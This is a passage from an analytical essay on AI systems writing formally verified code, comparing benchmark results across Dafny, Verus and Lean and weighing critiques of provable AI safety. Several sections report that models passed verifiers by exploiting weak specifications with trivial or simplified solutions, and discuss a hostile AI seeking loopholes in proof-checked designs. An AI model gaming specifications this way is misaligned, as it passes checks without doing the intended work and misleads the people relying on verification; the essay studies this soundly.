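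Bursuc and colleagues' main evidence is the speed of progress. On DafnyBench the best single model went from 68% to 89% in little over a year. They also cite progress in writing formal proofs of mathematical theorems. On MetaMath, a large library of such proofs, they report a rise from 21% to over 82% between 2020 and 2022. (Tegmark and Omohundro put OpenAI's 2020 system at 56.5%, so the 21% presumably belongs to an earlier one.) On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, the best result rose from 50% in mid-2024 to 99.6% in August 2025. The analogy with mathematics is good for writing proofs but weaker for vericoding, where the model must also choose a program that it can prove correct. Still, Yao's later result of 95.0% on a subset of the Lean tasks is the kind of jump that Bursuc and colleagues predicted.

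Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and works at Amazon Web Services, thinks AI is making formal verification practical for ordinary software. He told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that users need not rely on Lean's kernel alone, because they can export a proof and run it through other checkers, two of which are themselves verified. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, since proofs are becoming easier to produce and nobody wants to review large amounts of AI-written code by hand.

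All of them can appeal to an argument about the cost of failure. When a model writes ordinary code and gets it wrong, the user may not notice. When it writes a bad proof, the verifier rejects it and the model tries again. Suppose that every attempt at a task costs $c$ and passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. The expected cost of a solution is then

$$\frac{c}{p},$$

so a model that succeeds once in five attempts costs five times as much as one that always succeeds, but the proofs it finally delivers are just as sound.

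Tegmark and Omohundro explain why a proof is easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one only requires reading it through once. The MetaMath checker is only 300 lines of Python. They add that splitting a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. A proof made of 40 yes-or-no choices has $2^{40}$ possibilities, about a trillion, but two separate halves of 20 choices have only $2^{20} + 2^{20}$, about two million.

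Omohundro extends the argument from models that make mistakes to hostile ones. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he proposes giving an untrusted AI a precise specification and requiring it to return a design and a proof that the design meets the specification. If a trusted checker accepts the proof, people can use the design without trusting the AI that made it.

The argument is right about bad proofs, but the published rates are shares of tasks solved, not values of $p$. Lean's 27% means that every model failed on the other 73% of tasks, so a user can't conclude from it that about four attempts will be enough. For some of the failed tasks $p$ may have been close to zero, and then $c/p$ has no useful bound. A user also can't tell from a long run of failures whether the task is hard or the specification is contradictory and impossible to satisfy.

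A more serious problem is a program that passes but does not do what the user wanted. If each attempt produces a good solution with probability $p$ and an unwanted one that the verifier accepts with probability $q$, then the share of unwanted programs among those accepted is

$$\frac{q}{p+q}.$$

With $p$ at 20% and $q$ at 1%, this is about 5%. On a harder task where $p$ is also 1%, it is 50%. Repeated attempts remove bad proofs but can raise the share of accepted results that exploit loopholes, and a hostile AI would look for loopholes on purpose. Omohundro's proposal therefore needs a specification with no loopholes.

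### Easy tasks and an unsolved problem

Zhao and colleagues, who built the ALGOVERI benchmark of textbook algorithms, hold that the high rates are due in large part to easy tasks, and that vericoding remains unsolved on problems with demanding specifications and algorithms. The team behind VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, holds the same view.

The short solutions in the 2025 benchmark give them some support. Bursuc and colleagues complain that many examples in earlier collections contain a single function and that a specification sometimes repeats an implementation, but they drew on several of those collections. They also found, checking by hand, that the models exploited weak Dafny specifications by giving trivial solutions.

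A specification can contain code that a model can reuse as its solution. For example, a specification for computing Fibonacci numbers would naturally define each number as the sum of the two before it and require the program to return the n-th. A model can copy that definition into the body of the program, and Dafny should accept it without an invariant. The result is correct, but it needs more than two million calls to compute the 30th number. A sensible program keeps the last two numbers and moves forward in a loop, but the model then has to find an invariant that relates both variables to the definition. Ordinary postconditions like those in the benchmark don't limit running time, so either program counts as a solved task.

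Zhao and colleagues' stricter count guards against such shortcuts, and both of their counts give rates well below those of the 2025 benchmark.

Easy problems cannot be the whole explanation, however, because many of the same problems appear in the benchmark's Verus and Lean versions, where the models mostly failed. The Lean tasks looked hard in September 2025 and much less hard after Yao's experiment. Harder benchmarks that are unsolved now may later be solved too, but a model that solves them will have shown its skill only on problems that come with a finished specification.

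### Specification as the constraint

In September 2026, Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus of Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, responded to an announcement by Boris Cherny, who leads the coding assistant Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had used a couple of short prompts to get Claude Opus 5.5 to describe a body of Anthropic's code formally, mostly in Lean, and to propose 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcome the result as bug-finding. But they argue that it does not show that the code is now correct, because as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to deciding what to prove.

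Tolmach and Klaus distinguish two gaps that a proof checker cannot close. One is between the code and the formal model of it. TypeScript, for example, has no verifier of this kind. If a language model describes a TypeScript program in Lean, it may leave out an error path, and the proof will then apply to a different program from the one that runs. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator based on a formal definition of the source language, because fixing a mistake in one of its rules corrects every translation that uses that rule. A check that takes less work is to run the model and the original program on the same random inputs and compare the results.

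The other gap is between the specification and what people want. "A valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result," they write. For example, before anyone can prove that a queue used by several parts of a program at once is correct, somebody must decide whether items have to leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations happen without interruption.

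Vericoding closes most of the first gap, because Dafny and Verus check the program the model wrote rather than a separate description of it, but it does not narrow the second gap.

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft, another verification company, also see specification as the constraint. Both worked on verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof that its 8,700 lines of C do exactly what its specification requires. Tolmach and Klaus point out that experts spent years on that specification before any proof could be useful.

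Both companies earn money from expertise in specification, so they benefit from this conclusion. But the vericoding benchmark also supports it, since roughly a quarter of the specifications in its hand check were too weak or badly translated.

Tolmach and Klaus, like Bursuc and colleagues, foresee people writing specifications while machines do the rest, but the two groups differ over how much work that leaves for people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help with specifications too, by proposing them, criticising them, and finding cases that two candidates treat differently. For the absolute-value method with the weak postcondition, such a tool could prompt a person to decide whether 0 is an acceptable answer for the input −3, which they can do at once without reading any formal logic. It is less clear whether this would work for an operating system, since somebody has to think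 of the second candidate.

### What proofs about code cannot reach

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that the worst dangers from AI lie outside code, though he does not object to proofs about code. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the software was free of certain bugs, but not that the rover would land. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those numbers, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

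A proof about physical harm would need a model of the physical world, and Dickson thinks such models are far out of reach. One of his examples, taken from Dalrymple and colleagues, is a system that decides whether a DNA sequence is safe to manufacture. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about the particular body. He expects AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models or data.

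He also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A hidden defect or back door would make the proof irrelevant. Someone using a chatbot over the internet also cannot tell whether the proof covers the system that answers.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says proving DNA safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He is broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software, but says "it's not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". He thinks anyone who built only tools for writing verified software would lose to competitors who built generally capable AI.

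Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental. One of his results is that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This alone proves little about practice, because deciding whether a formula in true-or-false logic can be satisfied is also NP-complete, and solvers routinely handle large formulas of that kind.

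*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's co-authors, treats Dickson's essay and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the two most substantive criticisms. Supporters have several answers. Martinez Suñe objects that Dickson attributes to them a promise of zero failures, whereas the framework asks for a quantified risk and allows a specification to contain probabilities. This is a fair correction. Dalrymple and colleagues show how an imperfect world model would enter the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that is proved safe within the model stays safe in the real world with a probability of at least

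$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in ten thousand, the formula gives about 90% after 1,000 steps but only 37% after 10,000. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. The formula provides no way to obtain a trustworthy value of $\varepsilon$, which is most of the difficulty for human behaviour or biology.

They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, then accurate models of the world must be possible. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a safety proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker only needs a model good enough for one plan that works.

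Omohundro's reply on LessWrong is more convincing because it is more modest. He wants DNA synthesis machines that refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a responsible authority, rather than proofs of which sequences are harmless. He also wants computers without security holes. People would decide which sequences to sign, so the machine would need correct software and tamper-resistant hardware but no model of the human body. Dickson's criticism still applies to the DNA example in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, which does require a model relating molecules to disease.

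A commenter in the same discussion, who supports proof-carrying code, points out that even the modest version has a limit, because it is much easier to specify that a program is safe from outside attack than that it won't harm other systems. One can prove that a program has no buffer overflows, a common kind of security hole, and perhaps that it always behaves as specified. But nobody knows how to state, let alone prove, that its harmless-looking requests will never trigger an undiscovered bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet.

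Dickson and Omohundro still agree on a good deal. Dickson thinks that verified code will be valuable in power plants and water treatment, and Omohundro mainly wants to protect such infrastructure. Success rates in Dafny, Verus and Lean are relevant to that goal, but they have almost no bearing on whether anyone can prove that a chatbot will do no harm.

### Five questions that divide the views

Dickson's objection would survive even the best possible results in vericoding. The other disagreements, and the prospects for the narrower plans, turn on five questions that evidence can at least partly answer:

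1. **Is writing verified code harder than proving existing code?** The safety plans need vericoding more, but the 2025 study did not compare the two tasks on equal terms.
2. **Why are rates higher in Dafny than in Verus and Lean?** If models merely lack practice in the other two languages, training should close the gap. If explicit proofs and machine-level details are harder in themselves, it may last.
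3. **How far can more attempts, better tools and training raise the rates?** Bursuc and colleagues expect rapid gains, and the argument that failure costs only computing time depends on an affordable number of attempts.
4. **Is a program that passes the verifier right?** Tolmach and Klaus think that this is now the main problem, and untrusted AI makes it worse.
5. **Does success on short functions extend to real software?** Operating systems and power-plant controllers are far larger than anything in the benchmark, and few of them come with a finished specification.

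## Whether writing verified code is harder than proving existing code

Vericoding can be harder than proving existing code because the model has to find an algorithm as well as a proof. It can also be easier because the model chooses the algorithm, and some algorithms are far easier to prove correct than others. A model that proves existing code has to work with whatever the programmer wrote.

### Finding an algorithm and choosing one

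The whole-number square root shows both effects. For n = 10 the answer is 3, because 3² ≤ 10 < 4². In Dafny the specification is short:

```
method Root(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
```

The postcondition defines a right answer but gives no method for finding one, so a vericoder must supply the method. Suppose instead that a programmer has already written a version of Newton's method, which keeps replacing a guess r with the average of r and n / r:

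```
{
  if n == 0 { return 0; }
  r := n;
  while r > n / r {
    r := (r + n / r) / 2;
  }
}
```

For n = 10 the guesses are 10, 5 and 3. A proof needs the invariant that r is at least 1 and that n < (r + 1)². A model could guess this from the postcondition, but it must also show that every pass preserves it. Let q be n / r rounded down, and let r′ be the next guess. Because of the rounding, n < r(q + 1) and r + q + 1 ≤ 2(r′ + 1), so

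$$4(r'+1)^2 \;\ge\; (r+q+1)^2 \;\ge\; 4r(q+1) \;>\; 4n.$$

The middle inequality holds because its two sides differ by (r − q − 1)², which cannot be negative. SMT solvers are unreliable with products and quotients of variables, so the author would probably have to write this argument out as a lemma.

A vericoder can avoid all of it by counting up from zero:

```
{
  r := 0;
  while (r + 1) * (r + 1) <= n
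    invariant r * r <= n
  { r := r + 1; }
}
```

The invariant is one half of the postcondition, and the other half follows when the loop stops, so the proof should need little or nothing else. But for n = 10¹² this loop runs a million times, while Newton's method needs about two dozen iterations. Either version would count as a solved task, as with the slow and fast Fibonacci programs.

Existing code may also be wrong. Starting Newton's method at n / 2 would save a pass, but the program would then divide by zero when n = 1. That version is incorrect, so every attempt to prove it will fail. A model that writes the code itself can choose a different starting value.

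On some tasks, a model writing verified code hardly needs an algorithm, because the specification already contains code that computes the answer. Task DA0600 in the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues is to count the multiples of a number within a range, and a one-line program that calls the specification's own formula should pass. Bursuc and colleagues expect models to use such shortcuts, and they hold the writer of the specification responsible for preventing them.

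The two effects combine in a simple way. Let $c$ be the share of tasks on which a model writes code that meets the specification, $p_{\text{own}}$ the share of those on which it also proves its code, and $p_{\text{given}}$ its success rate at proving code that somebody else wrote. Vericoding is the easier task whenever

$$c \cdot p_{\text{own}} > p_{\text{given}}.$$

Having to find an algorithm pushes $c$ below 1, and being able to choose one pushes $p_{\text{own}}$ above $p_{\text{given}}$.

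### Whether the Dafny comparison is fair

Claude Opus 4.1 proved 89.2% of the DafnyBench programs but wrote verified code for only 67.0% of the tasks made from the same collection, a gap of 22 points. Bursuc and colleagues found that models write implementations easily, so $c$, the share of tasks for which the model wrote a correct program, was probably high. If it was 95%, Opus 4.1 proved only about 71% of its own correct programs. That would be strange for a model that can choose programs that are easy to prove, unless the proving test included part of the proof.

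In DafnyBench, Loughridge and colleagues left the lemmas in place (1.4 per program on average, and 35 in one program), whereas Bursuc and colleagues deleted all helper lemmas and proofs along with the implementation. A DafnyBench version of the Newton program would keep the chain of inequalities as a proved lemma, and the model would only have to restore the invariant. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that includes the 2025 rerun, describes the skill that DafnyBench measures as "localized SMT-guided verification repair", which is more accurate than "proving existing code".

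The tests also differ in other ways, and not all of the differences favour proving.

| | Proving test | Vericoding tasks from DafnyBench | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemmas, termination measures, ghost variables | kept | deleted | proving |
| Attempts | 10 | 5 for most tasks | proving |
| Tasks that pass untouched | 26.9% | none | proving |
| What must pass | a whole file, with 2.1 methods on average | one method and what it depends on | vericoding |
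| What the model returns | the whole program | only the missing parts | vericoding |

Correcting for the extra attempts and the programs that pass untouched would shrink the gap from 22 points to about 14. This probably overcorrects, because a program that verifies without hints tends to be an easy vericoding task too, and the correction removes such programs from only one side. The whole-file rule, by contrast, makes the gap look smaller. If the methods in a file were equally hard and independent, a rate of 89.2% for files averaging 2.1 methods would mean about 95% per method, and the gap would grow by five or six points.

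The deleted lemmas could matter more than any of this. If a third of the vericoding tasks come from programs that rely on a lemma, and the model fails to reinvent it in half of those cases, deleting the lemmas would lower the success rate by about 17 points. Both shares are guesses, but neither is extreme, so the test design could account for most or all of the 22-point gap. The gap is therefore poor evidence that vericoding is inherently harder.

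DafnyBench also makes proving existing code look easier than it would be on ordinary software, because every program in it has a known proof. Loughridge and colleagues had about 5,000 Dafny files from GitHub after removing duplicates. They then dropped the files that Dafny rejected and those that belonged to another collection, which left 1,112. A rejected file might be wrong or unfinished, or it might need other files or a different version of Dafny. The remaining programs are also probably unusually well suited to proof, since people wrote them in a verification language and had already proved them.

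Correct code can also be hard to prove. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from programming-contest problems. For each problem, a coding agent wrote a specification and a Rust program and tried to write a Verus proof, with help from human experts if it got stuck. The researchers attempted 1,360 problems and abandoned 354, or 26%, because no proof had passed after two stages of 20 minutes each. The largest group of failures, 159 problems, needed a proof that a greedy or dynamic-programming method finds the best answer.

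Existing code is sometimes hard to prove because it uses a feature the verifier doesn't support. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, describe a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean. One of the contest programs called the standard floating-point square root, which the tool cannot handle, so they replaced it with a whole-number square root before proving anything. A model writing both the code and the proof could have used the whole-number version from the start.

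### Code and proof measured separately

Two benchmarks test writing code and proving existing code separately. On both, models did well at the writing and badly at the proofs, which suggests that finding the algorithm is not the main difficulty.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026) assembled the 189 Lean tasks in *VERINA* by hand. Each task has a plain-language description, a reference program, a formal specification and a set of tests, so the researchers can test each part separately. OpenAI's o3 did best but proved fewer than one in twenty. An earlier version of the paper (2025) argues that Dafny and Verus pose largely the same difficulties as Lean.

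VeriContest supports that argument for Verus. It contains 1,006 problems from the contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces, and Xie and colleagues tested ten models on it. The first version, from May 2026, evaluated models on 946 problems, and its rates differ slightly from those in the revised version. GPT-5.5 scored highest on all four tasks in the table in both versions. Every rate is for a single attempt.

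| Task | VERINA, o3 | VeriContest, GPT-5.5, May 2026 | VeriContest, GPT-5.5, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.6% | 92.18% | 97.51% |
| Specification | 52.3% | 48.31% | 57.16% |
| Proof | 4.9% | 13.95% | 13.82% |
| Specification, code and proof together | – | 5.29% | 6.76% |

In VeriContest, code passes if it gives the right output on every test within one second. A generated specification passes if it meets two conditions. Its precondition must be equivalent to the reference precondition, and its postcondition must accept the correct outputs and reject about ten times as many wrong ones. Where the automatic checks fail, experts compare the specifications by hand. For the proof task, the model receives the reference specification and code and can't change either.

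GPT-5.5 could write nearly all the programs, but when given correct programs with their specifications, it failed to prove six out of seven. Its proof rate fell from 30.4% on the easiest Codeforces problems to 3.7% on the hardest, while its code rate was at least 95.8% at every level of difficulty. The median reference solution has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof, which shows how much work the proofs take.

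These code rates are for descriptions in ordinary language, whereas a vericoder starts from a formal specification. When GPT-5.5 received only the specification, its code rate fell from 97.51% to 77.44%. This 20-point drop is the closest available measure of how much having to find an algorithm from a specification lowers the code rate. It probably overstates the effect in vericoding, for two reasons. First, a common mistake was to write executable code with `int` and `nat`, Verus types that exist only in ghost code. Verus reports this as an error, and a model with several attempts can correct it. Second, the tests impose a time limit that vericoding does not, so a slow program, such as one that counts up to the square root, might fail the tests but still succeed in vericoding.

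Adding the description to the specification raised the code rate of all ten models, to 84.49% for GPT-5.5. Bursuc and colleagues found no benefit from adding descriptions to vericoding tasks. The two results are compatible if descriptions help models write code but success on most vericoding tasks depends on the proof.

The combined task offers an indirect test of whether freedom makes proofs easier, because the model proves its own code there. If the three parts were independent, GPT-5.5's rates would multiply to

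$$0.5716 \times 0.9751 \times 0.1382 \approx 7.7\%.$$

Its actual rate was 6.76%, about nine problems fewer, a difference that chance could explain. For the other nine models, the actual rate was higher than the product. Those models may have written programs that were easier to prove, but the same pattern would appear if some problems were easy at every stage. The time limit also rules out many slow programs that would be easy to prove. There is no clear evidence in these rates that being free to choose the program helps much, at least when the code has to be fast.

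### Why proof rates vary so much

Proof rates vary widely between sets of programs. *AutoVerus* (2024) presents a system of the same name that drafts a proof, refines it, and then repairs it using the verifier's error messages. Given the 150 small Rust programs in Verus-Bench and their specifications, the system wrote Verus proofs for 137 (91.3%) in up to three tries, 122 of them on the first try. It proved all 38 programs in a group that tests loop invariants and 68 of the 78 translated from short Python exercises. Like Verus-Bench, the proof task in VeriContest tests proving existing code, but the best model scored 14% on it.

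These two rates differ by 77 points, more than three times the Dafny gap between proving and vericoding. This comparison is also imperfect, because AutoVerus is a purpose-built system and GPT-5.5 had only one attempt. But it shows that we can learn almost nothing about which task is harder by comparing a proving rate and a vericoding rate from different collections.

The number of attempts accounts for some of the difference. On a sample of 200 VeriContest problems, GPT-5.5's proof rate rose from 14.5% after one repair round to 48.5% after ten. Serbanuta and colleagues gave the newer Claude Opus 5.5 up to ten attempts at each of the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The reference proofs had been public since May 2026, before Opus 5.5 was released, so the model may have been trained on some of them.

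Memory is less likely to explain the main result of Serbanuta and colleagues, who work at a company that verifies code for customers. They translated the benchmark into Lean, where no proofs of these programs existed, and agents running Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,007 problems, including 61 that the May evaluation had left out. The agents could run Lean as often as they liked and consult worked examples and other finished proofs. With that help, agents can now prove existing code correct at this level of difficulty, but the result does not show what a model can do without it.

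A vericoder can always write the program first and then prove it. If an agent can prove nearly any correct program of this size, its vericoding rate will therefore be close to $c$, the share of tasks on which it writes correct code. Writing the code would then be the limiting step. The 95.0% that Yao reported for an agent on Lean vericoding tasks is consistent with this. The reasoning is less secure for programs in general, because VeriContest had already discarded the 26% of attempted problems that nobody proved in the time allowed.

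The proof was the hard part for 2025 models given only a few attempts. Neither part is very hard for the newest agents when the programs are short, and any remaining difference between the two tasks may be too small to see without harder problems.

### An experiment that would settle it

*VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong et al., 2025) came close to a direct comparison. It took human solutions to problems from VerifyThis, an annual verification competition, and removed different parts. The model must write the code and its proof in 195 tasks, only the proof in 90, and the specification in another 196. Each model had five attempts, and the best solved 16.0% overall. That rate mixes all three kinds of task and five verification tools, so it cannot show which kind is harder. The tasks also vary in how much of the solution they leave in place.

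A controlled experiment would give the same model the same problems under three conditions:

| Condition | The model receives | Rules for the code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | specification and reference program | no changes |
| Open code | specification and reference program | any changes, or a new program |
| No code | specification only | the model writes its own |

The missing comparison in earlier work is the open-code condition, because it separates the two effects. If $F$, $O$ and $N$ are the success rates with fixed code, open code and no code, then

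$$F - N = (O - N) - (O - F).$$

$O - N$ measures how much having to find an algorithm hurts performance, and $O - F$ measures how much being free to choose one helps. The gap between proving and vericoding is the difference between these two quantities.

A fair comparison would have to remove all lemmas, invariants, assertions, termination measures and ghost variables in every condition, and give the model the same number of attempts and the same token limit. An extra run that gives the model existing code with the lemmas left in, as DafnyBench does, would show how much of the gap comes from keeping them. Running the accepted programs on ordinary tests with a time limit would show how often a model had succeeded by choosing slow code.

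VeriContest would suit this experiment because each problem comes with a specification, a program, a proof and tests. If the outcome differed between two conditions on a fifth of the 1,006 problems, the standard error of the difference in success rates would be about 1.4 percentage points, so a real gap of five points would be easy to detect. In the Verus run by Serbanuta and colleagues, a proof cost about a dollar, so the experiment would probably cost several thousand dollars.

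The choice of model also matters, because one that proves every program would score near 100% in all three conditions and the experiment would show no difference between them. To avoid this, the researchers could use a weaker model, allow fewer attempts, or add the 354 problems that VeriContest abandoned. They could also put known bugs into some of the reference programs. Those tasks would be impossible if the code were fixed, but a model allowed to change the code could repair the program and then prove it, which is closer to the choice that owners of old software face.

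## Why rates are higher in Dafny than in Verus and Lean

Together, the models tested in 2025 wrote verified code for 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Dafny might find more of the proof automatically, or there might be less to prove about Dafny programs. The models might also have had more relevant practice in Dafny during training. Or the Dafny tasks might have been easier, in which case we can learn little about the languages from the gap.

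### What a model has to write in each language

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. Each pass computes the middle of the range from `lo` to `hi`:

```
m := (lo + hi) / 2;
```

This line takes the programmer no extra work in Dafny. An `int` has no largest value, so the sum cannot overflow, and Z3 proves without help that lo ≤ m < hi whenever lo < hi. The programmer doesn't have to manage memory either, because Dafny programs run with a garbage collector, which frees memory that the program no longer needs. The program can also copy or slice a sequence freely.

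Verus rejects the equivalent line because `lo + hi` can exceed the largest value of `usize`, Rust's type for list positions, even when both positions are valid. The author has to write `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` instead, or add a precondition that limits the length of the list. Java's standard library contained this overflow bug for years.

Verus also has separate types for running code and for proofs. A position in a list is a `usize` in the program but an `int` in a statement about the list, so the programmer has to keep converting between the two. Zhao and colleagues print solutions to a simple search task in all three languages, and the Verus solution has lines that only convert between types. It also has six loop invariants, compared with three in Dafny. One of the extra invariants repeats the precondition that the list is sorted. By default, Verus checks the body of a loop using only the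 loop's invariants, so the programmer has to restate anything the proof needs from before the loop.

Rust manages memory without a garbage collector by giving every value one owner, which may lend the value to many readers or to one writer, but not to both at once. The obvious design for a tree whose nodes point back to their parents breaks this rule, so a model has to find another, such as keeping the nodes in a vector and referring to them by index. But ownership makes some proofs easier, because nothing else can change a value while one part of the program is writing to it. Dafny code that uses mutable objects has to declare what each method may change. The Dafny tasks that Zhao and colleagues print avoid this by using sequences, which never change.

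Lean accepts the midpoint line because its natural numbers have no upper limit, but the model has to prove lo ≤ m < hi explicitly. It can do this in one word if it knows to use the tactic `omega`, which proves linear statements about whole numbers. `omega` usually fails on a statement that multiplies two variables, and the model may then need a theorem from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Mathlib is very large, and Lean rejects a theorem name unless it is exact.

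### Whether the tasks were equal

The mix of task sources explains almost none of the gap between languages in the 2025 benchmark. The tasks came from eight sources (not counting FVAPPS), some easier than others, but the proportions were similar in all three languages. With Dafny's exact mix, the rates would be 44.0% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean, almost the same as the published ones. Weighting every source equally gives 79% in Dafny, 40% in Verus and 28% in Lean.

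Leaving out NumpyTriple, where the models solved only 7.6% of the 603 Lean tasks, doesn't change the gap much either. Lean's rate rises to about 33% and Dafny's to about 84%, so Dafny's lead shrinks from 55 points to 50.

The VERINA tasks are a better test of the translations, because people originally wrote them for Lean. If translation made tasks harder, the Lean rate should be relatively high here, but at least one model solved 87.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 46.8% in Verus and 25.4% in Lean. Lean has 32 more of these tasks than Dafny (189 versus 157), but they cannot explain the difference. The models solved 48 of the Lean tasks, so even if they failed all 32 extra ones, their rate on the others would be only 31%.

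A translated task can be a different problem from the original. Zhao and colleagues compare the 2025 benchmark's three versions of a task to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the answer is 3, because 3, 4, 5 is one of the longest. The Dafny and Verus versions only require a result between zero and the length of the list, so a program that always returns 0 passes, while the Lean version requires the right answer. The task is probably from VERINA, because the names in the Lean file follow VERINA's pattern.

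Mismatches like this exaggerate Dafny's lead over Lean but do not explain its lead over Verus, which had the same weak specification here. Bursuc and colleagues checked a sample of successful solutions by hand and found many weak specifications in Verus, which would have raised its rate.

Other flaws lowered the rates in Verus and Lean. The automatic scan flagged 177 Verus files for problems with ghost types. It also flagged 53 Lean files, 49 of them from BigNum, in which the specification relies on a function whose definition is just `sorry`. The model is not allowed to fill in that definition, and without it, the model can prove almost nothing about the function. But even if all the flagged tasks were impossible, excluding them would raise the Verus rate only to 48% and leave the Lean rate at 27%.

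The gap between Dafny and Verus is smallest, at 18 points, on VerifiedCogen, the only source originally written in Verus. Models may have seen these programs in training, or Verus specifications written by people may be easier to work with than machine translations. The tasks also seem easy, since the models solved 96% of them in Dafny, and this may have kept the gap small.

Neither the mix of sources nor the flagged files can explain Dafny's lead. Unequal specifications might explain some of it, but nobody has counted how many tasks have them, as the subsequence task does.

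### The same problems in all three languages

Zhao and colleagues built ALGOVERI to remove this doubt, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. Formal methods experts hand-wrote specifications for 77 classical algorithms, with the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The problems include heaps, red-black trees, sorting, graph algorithms, dynamic programming and Gaussian elimination. In ALGOVERI's version of the subsequence task, the specifications in all three languages require that an increasing subsequence of the returned length exists and that none is longer.

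For some of the hardest tasks, the team also used Lean to check the specifications. They proved that every clause can be satisfied and that leaving out any clause would allow unwanted behaviour. For example, without the clause requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input, a sorting program could return any sorted list.

The table gives the percentage of the 77 tasks that each model solved, first counting every solution the verifier accepted and then only those that also passed the filter for the intended algorithm. GPT-5.3 Codex had 8 repair rounds and the other models had 15. "Ten runs" counts a task as solved if any of ten separate runs succeeded.

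| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 49.4 → 42.9 | 14.3 → 11.7 | 23.4 → 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.8 → 40.3 | 26.0 → 24.7 | 9.1 → 7.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.6 → 30.5 | 7.8 → 6.5 | 5.2 → 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.0 → 13.5 | 7.7 → 7.0 | 12.6 → 7.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs | 44.2 → 28.6 | 13.0 → 10.4 | 26.0 → 14.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 → 18.3 | 9.5 → 9.1 | 3.8 → 3.8 |
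| Qwen3-235B, ten runs | 32.5 → 29.9 | 13.0 → 13.0 | 6.5 → 6.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 23.8 → 17.3 | 7.7 → 6.5 | 3.6 → 3.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, ten runs | 35.1 → 33.8 | 11.7 → 10.4 | 5.2 → 5.2 |
| Devstral-2 | 9.1 → 6.1 | 8.1 → 7.3 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| Devstral-2, ten runs | 33.8 → 18.2 | 14.3 → 13.0 | 6.5 → 6.5 |

Rates are still higher in Dafny when the specifications are matched. The only exception is Devstral-2's single-run result, which is about one percentage point higher in Verus after the filter. That difference is within the variation between the model's runs, and over ten runs its rate is also higher in Dafny.

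Neither Verus nor Lean has consistently higher rates. After the filter, Gemini 3 Flash solved 19 tasks in Verus and 6 in Lean, but GPT-5.3 Codex solved 9 in each. GPT-OSS-120B did equally well in both on single runs, but over ten runs it solved 11 tasks in Lean and 8 in Verus. The 2025 ranking of Verus above Lean therefore seems to depend on the models and tasks.

Besides cheating, the filter caught simplified versions of the requested algorithm. For example, some models left path compression out of union-find, a data structure that records which items belong to the same group. Path compression speeds up later lookups, but the specification did not require it.

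This filter changes the comparison between languages. It removed 12 of Gemini's 43 accepted solutions in Dafny but only one of 20 in Verus, which cut Dafny's lead from 30 percentage points to 16. Dafny leads with or without the filter, at least for the strongest models. The filter also removed half of the 18 Lean solutions by GPT-5.3 Codex, which would otherwise have done clearly better in Lean than in Verus. A language model can misjudge a solution, and Zhao and colleagues treat the filter as a sanity check in addition to the verifier.

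ALGOVERI's matched specifications may be unnatural in Lean, which Zhao and colleagues concede but consider unavoidable if the problems are to be the same. In the subsequence task, for example, their Lean version defines an increasing list by comparing the elements at every pair of positions, much as one would in Dafny. The 2025 benchmark's Lean version instead uses `List.Pairwise`, a library definition with ready-made theorems. ALGOVERI's Lean specification for maximum flow adds up flows by stepping through a list. According to a comment in the file, the sum is hard to define without `Finset`, Mathlib's type for finite sets. Mathlib has many theorems about sums over a `Finset`, but a model that works with the list version has to prove some of the same facts itself.

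Models may therefore succeed more often with specifications in Lean's own style than they do on the Lean tasks in ALGOVERI. This is less of a concern for the comparison of Dafny and Verus, which share a style of specification.

### Where the models get stuck

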